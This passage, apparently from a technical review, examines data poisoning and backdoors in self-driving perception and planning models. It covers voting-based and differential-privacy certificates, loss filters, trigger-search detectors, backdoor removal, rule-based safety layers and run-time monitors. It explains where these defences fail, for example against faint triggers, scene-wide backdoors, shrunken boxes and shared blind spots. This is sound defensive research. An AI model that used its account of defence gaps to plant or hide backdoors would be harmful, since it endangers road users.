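Every guarantee depends on something the company trusts. If the company starts from pretrained weights, it must either trust the supplier or include the supplier's training data in D. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) relies on a small vetted set of recordings to give clean-looking demonstrations more weight in training, so a wrong recording in that set could undermine the method.

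### Voting among separately trained models

The simplest certificate for deep networks comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Applied to recorded drives, their method works like this:

1. A fixed rule assigns each drive to one of k parts, using only the content of that drive.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same model.
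3. On the road, all k models choose an action, and the car takes the one with the most votes.

Adding or removing a drive changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. Suppose that 50 models face a pedestrian, and 34 vote to brake while 16 vote to proceed. Each corrupted drive can turn at most one vote from "brake" to "proceed", which shrinks the lead of 18 by two. After eight such changes the vote is 26 to 24 and the car still brakes. After nine it is 25 to 25, so the result depends on the rule for ties. The decision therefore survives eight corrupted drives, or nine if ties go to braking. In general, if the leading action has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the decision survives

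⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 0 if the leading action wins ties and 1 if it loses them.

The guarantee applies even if the developer does not know whether its data are clean. If making up to eight changes to its data cannot alter the vote, and its data differ from the clean data by at most eight changes, then models trained on the clean data would have made the same decision.

Altering a drive can change two votes instead of one. If the assignment rule depends on a drive's content, the altered version may be assigned to a different part, so one model loses a good drive and another gains a bad one. Levine and Feizi count this as two changes, so a tolerance of eight changes covers only four altered drives. A company could limit each altered drive to one vote by assigning drives according to something an attacker cannot change.

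The choice of rule for assigning drives to models could help even more with accidental errors. If a company assigned drives by vehicle, a camera that slipped out of position on one car would affect only one model, however many drives that car recorded. But if one labelling firm supplied the boxes for every drive, a fault in its script could still change all 50 votes.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The models vote on whatever the camera sees, including a sticker, so a car could compute the margin while driving.

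Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They also tested a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images, in which each model can learn from all the images but uses only its own share of the labels. "Tolerance" in the table is the largest number of changes to the training data for which half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

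| What may be corrupted | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Images and labels | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

An ensemble of k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes to the training data, so a larger ensemble could tolerate more. With 100 models, however, each one learns from only about nine images per sign, which is too few to do well, and their votes are spread across different signs. The labels-only variant avoids this problem because its models share what they learn from the unlabelled images. It is well suited to defending against a dishonest annotator but not against an attacker who stages scenes on the street, because a planted image could corrupt the part that all the models share. Faulty pretrained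 weights would cause the same problem if all 50 models started from them.

Twenty images are about 0.05% of the dataset, and at that tolerance half of the test images have no guarantee of a correct answer. The vote is probably much harder to corrupt than the certificate indicates, because the proof assumes that one bad example is enough to corrupt a model. In the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor needed 50 to 90 examples. If each driving model needed 90, an attacker would need about 900 well-placed drives to corrupt ten of the 50 votes. But this estimate is based on known attacks, and a certificate also has to hold against new ones.

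*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the voting by assigning each training example to several models in a planned pattern, which yields somewhat larger certificates than giving each model a separate part of the data.

### From labels to driving decisions

A traffic-sign classifier gives one answer per image, while a driving policy makes a sequence of decisions that affect each other. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the voting method to offline reinforcement learning. They split the recorded trajectories into 30, 50 or 100 parts, trained a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. They derived two certificates, one for the action in a given situation and one for the total reward over a run.

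One of the three test environments was Highway, a motorway simulator. The policy receives the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles and picks from a short list of actions. The other two were Atari games: Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, and Breakout, in which the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle. With 50 policies and a plain vote at each step, decisions in Highway stayed the same despite an average of 6.5 to 8 changes to the training data, depending on the learning algorithm. Replacing a recording counts as two changes, so this equals three or four altered drives. The averages were about 17 changes in Freeway and just over 2 in Breakout.

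The published averages do not separate dangerous situations from routine ones, so they cannot show whether the certificate is weaker when the danger is greater. Wu and colleagues argue that the decisions with the narrowest votes tend to be the critical ones, such as when the ball approaches the paddle. If the same holds for driving, the certificate would be weakest when a half-hidden child steps out. But a pedestrian in full view would probably produce a nearly unanimous vote to brake.

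To widen the narrow voting margins, Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over the last few steps. This helped in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep going, but made the driving much worse in Highway. With one learning algorithm, the average reward in Highway fell from 29.1 with a plain vote to 13.4 when the votes covered four steps. An ordinary policy trained on all the data averaged 28.9. Good driving in this simulator meant changing the action in more than half of the steps, and pooling old votes made the car slow to react.

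The reward certificate needs a further step, because corruption that changes one action also changes every situation after it. Wu and colleagues compute which actions the vote could produce with r corrupted trajectories, follow each action to the next situation, and repeat. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest total reward in the resulting tree.

Working out which actions corruption could produce is more informative than asking only whether it could change the action. Suppose that of 20 policies, ten vote to keep the lane, nine to brake and one to swerve, and that corruption can change five votes. It could easily change the result from "keep the lane" to "brake". But "swerve" can get at most six votes, and it could win with six only if both other actions fell to six or below, or to five or below if "swerve" loses ties. That would take at least seven changes, more than the five possible, so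 the car will not swerve. For safety, it is often enough to rule out the dangerous action, even if several acceptable ones remain possible.

The tree grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and 30 in Highway, where 30 steps is a full run. The method also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This certificate does not apply directly to a real car, because other drivers do not behave identically each time and steering angles vary continuously instead of coming from a short list.

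### Limiting the influence of each drive

In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) removed both restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique for keeping individual records secret. If nobody can tell from a trained model whether a record was in the training set, that record cannot have changed the model much, even if it was corrupted.

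To protect whole drives, the developer picks a random batch of drives at each training step and computes the change in the weights that each drive would cause. The developer shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit to that limit, then averages the changes, adds random noise and updates the model. The limit caps each drive's influence on the update, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

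A training method A is differentially private for r changes, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible trained policies

Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, and both grow with r. The ε for 100 corrupted drives is roughly 100 times the ε for one.

The bound on reward follows in a few lines. Let the total reward of a drive lie between 0 and b. The expected reward J equals the probability that the reward exceeds t, added up over all t from 0 to b. Corruption can multiply each of those probabilities by at most e^ε and add at most δ, so J(corrupted) ≤ e^ε J(clean) + bδ. The definition treats D and D′ alike, so the same inequality holds with the two swapped, and rearranging it gives

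J(corrupted) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(clean) − bδ).

For example, if b = 100, the clean reward is 90, ε = 0.5 and δ is tiny, the corrupted policy's expected reward is at least about 54.6. The proof doesn't depend on what the actions are or how the surroundings respond, so it applies to steering angles and unpredictable traffic.

A separate certificate covers actions, based on the share of trained policies that choose each one. If 68% would brake and 32% would proceed, braking remains the most common choice as long as e^(−ε) × 0.68 > e^ε × 0.32, which holds for ε below about 0.38 when δ is negligible. But the developer has to estimate these shares from a limited number of policies. Liu and colleagues trained 50 and worked at 99.9% confidence. At that confidence, a 34 to 16 vote for braking is consistent with a true share as low as 44%, so it would get no certificate. The same vote survived eight corrupted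 drives under Deep Partition Aggregation, because the 50 models are the whole system in that method and no shares have to be estimated.

### The 7% result

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Freeway, Breakout and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous movements, but not on a driving simulator. Their main result is that performance drops by at most 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 7% is for Freeway, and the figures for Breakout were 2.05% and 0.0075%.

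The improvement is much smaller in numbers of recordings. The two studies used datasets of very different sizes, and COPA's percentages only make sense for its own, larger ones:

| Game and method | Recorded games | Share tolerated | Number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, Wu and colleagues | 121,892 | 0.008% | About 10 |
| Freeway, Liu and colleagues | 976 | 7.17% | 70 |
| Breakout, Wu and colleagues | 209,049 | 0.0075% | About 16 |
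| Breakout, Liu and colleagues | 3,648 | 2.05% | About 75 |

The new method therefore tolerates about five to seven times as many corrupted recordings, not hundreds of times as many. This is still an advance. Liu and colleagues describe their largest action certificates as about five times those of COPA, and the new certificate covers complete games, while COPA's covers only their first part. If poisoning a model takes a roughly constant number of examples, as the language-model experiments suggest, then the number of corrupted recordings tolerated is the better measure.

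Noise makes the policies worse even when the data are clean. With one algorithm, medium noise reduced the average reward from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway and from 385 to 321 in Breakout. With this much noise, the policies scored about as well as COPA's. Their decisions withstood an average of 58.7 corrupted recordings in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA, but only 7.6 in Breakout, compared with 6.6 for COPA.

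The best results also rely on Rényi differential privacy, a refinement of the theory that tracks the effect of repeated noisy updates more accurately. With the simpler formula above, the guarantee for the average decision in Freeway covered 0.7 corrupted recordings instead of 58.7.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own method. When they flipped the sign of the rewards in 10% of the Half Cheetah recordings, the average reward fell from 87.0 to 68.5, while the certificate guaranteed 48.8. With 20% corrupted, the reward was 61.0 and the guarantee 23.2. These gaps mean that either the bound is loose or a stronger attack would bring the reward closer to it.

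### Steering angles and triggers

The most direct application to cars comes from Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) in *Abstract Gradient Training*, which builds on *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). They train one ordinary model and, during training, calculate a range for each weight that covers every value it could have reached if up to n examples had been corrupted. At each step, they bound the update that each example could cause, assume the worst for n of them and widen the ranges accordingly. Running the finished model with these ranges instead of single weights gives a range of possible outputs for each image.

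The steering experiment used a small network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image. The network was trained on five videos from the Udacity self-driving dataset, then only its last layers were retrained on a sixth video, which had difficult lighting and labels that might be wrong in some frames. In one example, 300 labels could each be off by up to 0.01 in the dataset's units, and the certificate gave a range for the steering angle in each frame. The ranges widened as the number of wrong labels grew, and they were highly sensitive to how wrong each label could be.

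A range of angles is more useful to a safety engineer than a guarantee that nothing changes, because the engineer can check whether every angle in the range keeps the car in its lane. But the certificate assumes that the five earlier videos and all the images are uncorrupted. It also covers only small label errors, whereas the planted lane labels in the study by Liao and colleagues were 60 pixels out of place. The researchers behind the certificate measured error on recordings and did not let the network steer, so the certificate does not cover errors that grow from one decision to the next.

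Ranges calculated this way tend to be too wide. In a toy problem with ten weights and 128 examples, one of which could have the wrong label, the quick method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact method reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. On handwritten digits, the quick method took seconds. Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method, took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models but gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

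*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) gives certificates that treat the planted training data and the trigger on the road as one attack. The budget limits how many training examples the attacker can corrupt, how far each image and label can change, and how far the test image can change. To defend against this attack, Rose and Oprea train each model on a small random sample with noise added to the images and sometimes the labels, and they also add noise to the test image. The random sample leaves out most of the corrupted examples, and the noise obscures the changes to those that remain. If 1% of the data is corrupted and each sample has 100 images, a sample contains one corrupted image on average, and 37% of samples contain none.

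For telling handwritten ones from sevens, one method certified correct answers on more than 45% of test images even if 2% of the training images were corrupted. An earlier method could certify almost none beyond 0.5% corruption. This is still a weak result, because a program that always answers "one" is right about half the time, and corrupted training data can't change its answers.

The trigger also has to be faint for the guarantee to hold. In the handwriting tests, the overall change to an image could measure at most 1, about the same as turning a single black pixel white. The white 3 × 3 square that Khan and Abusaqer used as a trigger measures 3 on the same scale. When Rose and Oprea allowed changes of up to 2 in the training images, adding noise was hardly better than random sampling alone. A sticker on a stop sign would be far outside this range.

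There seems to be no published poisoning certificate for object detection, although most self-driving cars rely on detectors to find people. Each detector outputs a list of boxes that varies in length, so a method that takes a vote among 50 detectors must first match the boxes that refer to the same person.

### Why an unchanged action may be unsafe

Sosnin and colleagues distinguish between certifying that corrupted training data cannot change a prediction (stability) and certifying that it cannot make the prediction wrong (correctness). Certifying correctness requires the right answer, which a car doesn't have on the road, so it can certify only stability.

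Suppose a company trains 50 detectors with the class list that leaves out wheelchair users. When a woman in a wheelchair crosses the street, all 50 may vote that the lane is empty. A unanimous vote gives the strongest possible certificate, since changing the result would take more than 24 further corrupted drives. The certificate remains valid even if the car hits her, because it compares the trained model with one trained on clean data, and here the "clean" data have the same omission.

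The guarantee also has to hold for many decisions in a row. If every decision in a drive is certified and the surroundings respond in the same way, the whole drive is unchanged. But a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 a minute. If each has a 99.9% chance of being certified, independently of the others, only 55% of one-minute drives are certified from start to finish. After the first uncertified decision, the car may be in a situation the certificates do not cover.

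### Why a reward bound can hide crashes

A guarantee on expected reward covers the whole drive, but it allows rare disasters. Suppose a drive scores 100 if it ends safely and 0 if the car crashes. A guarantee that performance drops by at most 50% then permits a crash in half of all drives. Even a guaranteed average score of 99 permits a crash in one drive in 100. To limit crashes to one in ten million drives, the guaranteed average would have to be 99.99999.

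A heavier penalty for crashing doesn't solve this, because it widens the range of possible rewards, b, and the bound subtracts bδ. With a range of one million and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound subtracts ten points before multiplying by e^(−ε).

It works better to apply the theory to the harm itself. A failure to yield is an event with a probability, so differential privacy limits it directly:

p(corrupted) ≤ e^ε · p + δ,

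where p is the probability with clean data. In the earlier example, a driverless car could fail to yield to a pedestrian in at most one encounter in ten million, so let p = 10⁻⁷. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁵. That is a hundred times p. A car that met its target exactly with clean data could, as far as the proof goes, fail to yield once in 100,000 encounters.

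Nearly all of this hundredfold gap comes from δ, which the developer can choose. In the standard formula for adding Gaussian noise once, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ with the same noise raises ε only from 1 to about 1.26. The bound then falls to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, less than four times p. Training adds noise many times, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the hundredfold gap is avoidable. A developer could in principle make up for the remaining increase by aiming for a failure rate with clean training data that is four times lower than the target.

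The Rényi version does not remove the problem. For an event with probability p, its bound is (e^ε p)^((α−1)/α), where α is a parameter greater than 1 that also affects ε. With ε = 1 and α = 10, a probability of 10⁻⁷ becomes about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The exponent has little effect on a reward near the top of its range but greatly increases a very small probability, so good results on game scores don't imply good results on rare harms.

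Making p small enough is harder. The bound starts from p, the failure rate of a policy trained with noise on clean data, and in the experiments that noise lowered the score in a simple game by about a sixth. No one has shown that a policy trained this way can drive a car, let alone that it would fail to yield only once in ten million encounters. An ε of 1 for 100 corrupted drives also requires an ε of about 0.01 for each drive, which takes far more noise than an ε of 1 for one drive.

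These probabilities are also averages over the random choices made in training, whereas a company releases one trained model to its whole fleet. An average failure rate of 10⁻⁵ could mean that every possible model fails once in 100,000 encounters, or that one model in 1,000 fails once in 100 encounters and the rest never fail. A company could detect a failure rate of one in 100 by testing in ordinary traffic, but not if the failures depend on a trigger it does not know.

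### What certification costs

Voting does not add much computation to training, because each of the 50 models learns from only a fiftieth of the data. The extra computation comes during driving, when all 50 have to process every camera frame. In COPA's tests, running a game with 50 policies and flexible pooling of votes took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, compared with 2.5 and 2 seconds for a single policy. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for small photographs. A car's computer has to react within a fraction of a second and could not run thousands of large networks.

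A company could train one small model to imitate the vote and install only that model. The guarantee would carry over to that model if the situations used to train it were clean and every vote on them had a certificate, but the proof would fail if even one vote were uncertified.

The models also lose accuracy, and rare groups are likely to lose the most. The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would average about ten per model if split among 50 models. But one person can account for up to 40 boxes in a scene, and each scene has to stay in one part, so many of the models might be trained on no wheelchair users. The vote could then fail to detect wheelchair users even though the full dataset contained them.

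Better algorithms can reduce this drawback but not eliminate it. Removing a drive counts as corruption, so a decision certified against r corrupted drives must stay the same when any r drives are removed. If only r drives show wheelchair users, the decision to brake for one can be certified only if the car would have learned to brake without those drives, for example from pedestrians in general.

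*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) quantifies this trade-off. According to the conjecture, if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n corrupted ones, up to a constant factor. If it holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible method, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Suppose a fleet has ten million clips, one in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, and a detector needs 100 such clips. Learning the task then takes about a million clips, so the fleet's data could tolerate around ten corrupted ones. Collecting ten times as many clips of wheelchair users, or finding a model that needs a tenth as many, would raise this to about 100.

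## Can corruption be caught before release or contained on the road?

No certificate covers a complete car, so companies rely on defences without proofs. Some act on the data before training or on the finished model. Others act while the car drives or after a new version reaches the fleet.

### Records and access control

A provenance record shows where each training example came from. It includes the vehicle and sensor, the date of the last calibration, the firm or model that added the labels, the version of the labelling guidelines and anyone who changed the file later. If a labelling script turns out to be faulty, the company can look up every clip it changed and every model trained on those clips.

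Such records can also reveal faults nobody was looking for. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a labelling firm has marked 10,000 pedestrians, none of them as wheelchair users. If the firm received a random share of the clips, the probability of this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so its class list or guidelines probably leave wheelchair users out. This check needs no machine learning, but it requires a rough estimate of how common wheelchair users are in the clips.

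Access control limits who can change the data. A company can keep the original recordings in storage that nobody can overwrite, require a second person to approve bulk changes to labels, and bar people who edit the training data from editing the test data. It can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. These measures don't help if the file was already wrong when it arrived, perhaps because the labelling firm was dishonest.

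The largest public effort against backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it uses. They recommend combining provenance checks with filtering and monitoring while the system runs.

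### A filter for planted examples

Filters look for planted examples by how a model responds to them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one called Anti-Backdoor Learning, or ABL. A rule such as "a sticker means a speed limit" is simpler than recognising signs in all weathers, so a model tends to learn it sooner. ABL uses this difference:

1. Train the model on all the data for a short time.
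2. Record the loss on every example and set aside the small share with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the rest.
4. Train in reverse on the examples set aside, changing the weights to raise the loss, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label.

Zhang and colleagues tested ABL on their segmentation backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the attack that labels cars as road from 94% to 78%, but clean performance also fell, from 63.1 to 58.8. For the attack that labels pavement as road, the success rate fell only from 93% to 91%. They credit ABL with mitigating an older, simpler attack, but that attack's success rate fell only from 18% to 16%.

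ABL works poorly here because only a few pixels in each planted image have false labels. If a car covers 3% of an image and the average loss per pixel is 0.40, learning the car's false label perfectly lowers the image's average only to 0.388. Clean images probably differ from one another by more than that, and the measured losses of clean and planted images overlapped heavily.

Inspecting the images worked no better on the lane data. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to find anomalies in 100 poisoned images, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Three programs for detecting artificially generated images each flagged less than 3% of the poisoned city scenes. The researchers report only that these programs were right about more than 90% of clean images, so the programs may have flagged clean images at least as often as poisoned ones.

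Checking labels can't catch corrupted data whose labels are correct. *Mirage* (2026) added a cluster of points to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 lidar frames and left every label unchanged. When the cluster was later placed on pedestrians, the detector trained on these frames reported a car instead 63% of the time. Part of the effect probably comes from the added points themselves, since a random cluster used in the same way caused the same error 29% of the time. The detector's score on clean data also fell by 6.1 points, which a developer might notice.

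### Why filters discard rare hazards

ABL removes examples with unusually low loss, whereas most tools for finding label errors flag examples with high loss. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the situation is rare in the training data.

Suppose a company has a million clips, of which 200 show a child stepping out from behind a bus, and it drops the 1% with the highest loss. That removes 10,000 clips. If the losses follow a bell curve, the number of child clips that survive depends on how much higher their average loss is:

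| Average loss of the child clips | Dropped | Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other clips | 2 | 198 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 18 | 182 |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 74 | 126 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 150 | 50 |
| 4 standard deviations higher | 191 | 9 |

A shift of three standard deviations is plausible for a sudden event that makes up 0.02% of the data. The company would lose three-quarters of these clips, and its average test score would hardly change. If the data also contained 100 planted clips that the model had learned easily, as ABL assumes, they would have low losses and the filter would keep them all.

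The simplest remedy is to have people review the flagged clips before deleting them. At two minutes each, 10,000 clips take about 330 hours, or two months of work for one person. Reviewers should have the lidar data and the next few seconds of the recording, because a label that looks wrong in one frame may be right.

A company can also compare clips only with others of the same kind. Dropping the highest 1% of the 200 child clips then removes only two. The method requires someone to have recognised "child behind a bus" as a category, and it fails if most labels in the category are wrong, as with the people behind parked cars.

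### Searching a finished model for triggers

A developer who buys a model may never see its training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. The most successful method in its competitions was trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger by trial and correction. As *BEAGLE* (2023) explains, the search starts with the model and a few clean images and looks for one small change that makes the model assign all of them to the same class. A common way to write this is

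minimise Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|,

where m marks the pixels that a patch covers, p is the patch's pattern and t is the class under suspicion. The sum is small when the patch makes the model f answer t for every image x, and the last term penalises large patches. The developer repeats the search for each class. Almost any model will answer "speed limit" if a picture of a speed-limit sign covers most of the image. If a few pixels are enough, the model may have a backdoor.

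Detectors are harder to search because one image contains many objects and thousands of candidate boxes. Adapted versions of older programs needed about 50 hours per model on average. ODSCAN, developed at Purdue University and its partners during TrojAI, needs a few hundred seconds. According to Reese and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Use a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes that an attack would most likely involve, such as "pedestrian" turned into "car".
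2. Place a trial patch near objects of the first class and adjust its colours and shape to raise the model's confidence in the second.
3. After a few adjustments, keep only the boxes that respond most strongly and continue with those.
4. Test the finished patch, and report a backdoor if it succeeds often enough and with high enough confidence.

ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 detectors, 290 of which had backdoors, compared with 61% for the adapted programs. The last step, telling backdoored models from clean ones, is difficult because patches can also fool clean models, sometimes more than 50% of the time, while the patch recovered from a backdoored model often works only 50% to 70% of the time.

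An accuracy of 94% is also less useful when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and ODSCAN misclassifies 6% of clean models and 6% of backdoored ones, it will flag about 60 clean models for every real backdoor. A flag is still useful because the search produces a patch that engineers can print and test on a closed road. If the patch fools a clean model, it exposes a weakness that is worth fixing.

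### Triggers that the search misses

ODSCAN fails on attacks that break its assumptions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on backdoors that affect the whole scene, for example by making every object disappear. ODSCAN classified every model as clean. Since half the models in each comparison had backdoors, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

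DistScan checks an object detector for a backdoor without looking for the trigger. A detector proposes many candidate boxes and then discards the duplicates. DistScan counts the classes among the candidates on clean images and compares their proportions with those in the training labels. The two are similar in a clean model, but planting a backdoor tends to shift the model's proportions even when no trigger is present. Across 288 models, DistScan was right 97% of the time.

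That figure is a best case, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "clean" and "backdoored" that worked best on the models they were testing. DistScan did less well on 360 further models with other attacks and detector designs, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ODSCAN averaged 0.58 on the same models. All these detectors worked on everyday photographs, not specifically road scenes.

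DistScan would also pass the detector that misses wheelchair users, because it compares a model with its training labels, and that detector learned its labels accurately. An untrusted supplier who provides the class counts could adjust them to match the corrupted model.

Patch searches do not apply to the triggers that Chen and colleagues used, which were manoeuvres by other cars. A search would have to cover the paths of several vehicles through time, and the researchers had trained the policy to ignore manoeuvres similar to the trigger. For a driving policy, testing in a simulator with many kinds of traffic is probably a better use of computing power. A SuperNet may need a separate search for each configuration, which would multiply the work.

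### Removing a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data, and pruning deletes parts of the network that clean images barely use. Zhang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues tried both:

| Fault | Treatment | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled as road | Fine-tuning, 1% of clean data | 94% | 91% |
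| Cars labelled as road | Fine-tuning, 5% of clean data | 94% | 62% |
| Cars labelled as road | Fine-tuning, 10% of clean data | 94% | 53% |
| Cars labelled as road | Pruning 10% of channels | 94% | 93% |
| Shifted lanes | Fine-tuning on clean data | 74% | 64% |
| Shifted lanes | Pruning 50 of 512 neurons | 74% | 74% |
| Shifted lanes | Pruning 400 of 512 neurons | 74% | 16% |

In the last row, the pruned detector's accuracy on clean roads had fallen from 74% to 21%. Its result looks like the best for lanes mainly because it could hardly draw any lanes, including false ones.

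TrojAI balanced the two effects with a score called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success by the share of clean accuracy that remains. The heavily pruned lane detector scores (74.2 − 15.9)/74.2 × 21.2/74.2, or about 0.22. The fine-tuned one scores at most 0.14, even if it lost no clean accuracy. The score therefore ranks a detector that is too inaccurate to use above one that works, so anyone who uses it should also set a minimum for clean accuracy.

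Fine-tuning on clean images does little because none of them shows the false rule to be wrong. Other methods, such as Selective Amnesia, change the weights more. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small clean dataset. Reese and colleagues report good results on image and language tasks. It is doubtful that a driving model could relearn how to handle rare situations from a small dataset.

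Removal works much better once someone has found the trigger. The developer can add the trigger to clean examples, keep the correct labels and retrain the model on them, which contradicts the false rule. When TrojAI researchers used recovered triggers to clean language models, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. But Reese and colleagues write that current methods "cannot guarantee that a Trojan is fully removed".

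Accidental faults with a known cause are easier to correct. If a detector misses wheelchair users because nobody labelled them, adding correct labels gives it the examples it lacked.

### A rule-based safety layer

Some faults will reach the road. A safety layer checks each planned action against fixed rules and overrides the learned planner when an action breaks them. A well-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

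d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v and w are the speeds of the following car and the car in front. The rule assumes that the following car accelerates at a during the response time ρ, which is the worst case, and then brakes at b or harder. It also assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

For two cars both travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 13.6 metres. If the object in front is stationary, w is zero and the required gap rises to 25.7 metres. When the gap is too small, the layer makes the car brake regardless of the planner's output.

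These rules are not learned from data, so poisoned drives cannot change them. They would help against several prediction and planning faults. If a manoeuvre backdoor made the car plan a left swerve into another vehicle, the rule for sideways distances would block it. In the system that Shuai and colleagues attacked, the world model forecast that the rider would vanish, but a separate detector could still detect the rider and the layer could brake. RSS helps less with a sudden unnecessary stop, because it makes the car behind responsible for keeping its distance. It also has no general rule about school buses, so it would not stop a car from passing one illegally at a safe distance.

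The layer's formula depends on the distances and speeds that perception supplies. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the formula has no distance to use and the layer does nothing. A wrong distance can be just as bad. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a detector draw boxes too small, which disrupts collision warnings that estimate distance from the boxes. If the estimate is inversely proportional to the height of the box, a box 20% too short makes a stationary car 22 metres away appear to be 27.5 metres away. The true gap is below the required 25.7 metres, but the layer does not brake because the estimated gap is above it.

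A safety layer can partly avoid this by requiring evidence that the road is clear. It might let the car continue only where lidar has measured the road surface, so that it treats the path as blocked by a solid object even if no detector recognises the object. RSS also requires caution where the view is blocked. For example, a car can slow down beside a parked bus without detecting a child behind the bus, but it must still detect the bus.

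### Monitors that run while the car drives

Run-time monitors are meant to detect when a model's output is unreliable. One approach is to alter the image and watch how the output changes. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), detections in images with a trigger stay unusually steady when the background changes, while detections in clean images stay steadier when other objects are added. Its method, TRACE, scored 30% better than earlier monitors on a standard measure of detection. *ODPure* (2026) goes further by trying to clean the image so that the detector can still use it.

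Monitors have performed poorly on driving scenes so far. Zhang and colleagues adapted three older ones to segmentation and tested them on an attack that makes the model label cars as road. One detected 9% of triggered images and another 1%. The best detected 38% at its most sensitive setting, with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

False alarms are a further problem. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. A car that braked for each one would be dangerous. Requiring ten flagged frames in a row would remove most isolated alarms but delay real alarms by about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Monitors that alter the image also need a lot of computation, since checking 20 altered copies of every frame means running the detector 200 more times each second.

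Simpler monitors may be more useful. A pedestrian in plain view cannot disappear between two frames, so a monitor can flag any tracked person who vanishes without leaving the scene or passing behind something. This check takes almost no computation and requires no knowledge of triggers. It will not help if the detector never reported the person.

### Redundant perception

A second perception channel can find what the first has missed. Suppose that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000, and that the car brakes if either one reports something. If their misses are independent, they both miss an object with probability

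10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as a shared class list. If β is that share and p is the miss rate of each channel, the probability that both miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 10⁻⁶ + 0.98 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in a million. The channels still agree with the labels just as often as before, but joint misses are 100 times as common. For a fleet that meets ten million pedestrians a year in situations where it must yield, this means ten joint misses a year instead of one in ten years.

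A third channel with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would reduce the independent part from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² but leave the shared part at 10⁻⁶. With two channels, the shared part is no larger than the independent part only if β is at most about 0.0001, meaning that at most one miss in 10,000 has a common cause.

The channels therefore need different training data, with separately made labels, as well as different sensors. Starting both from the same pretrained weights could also give them the same fault.

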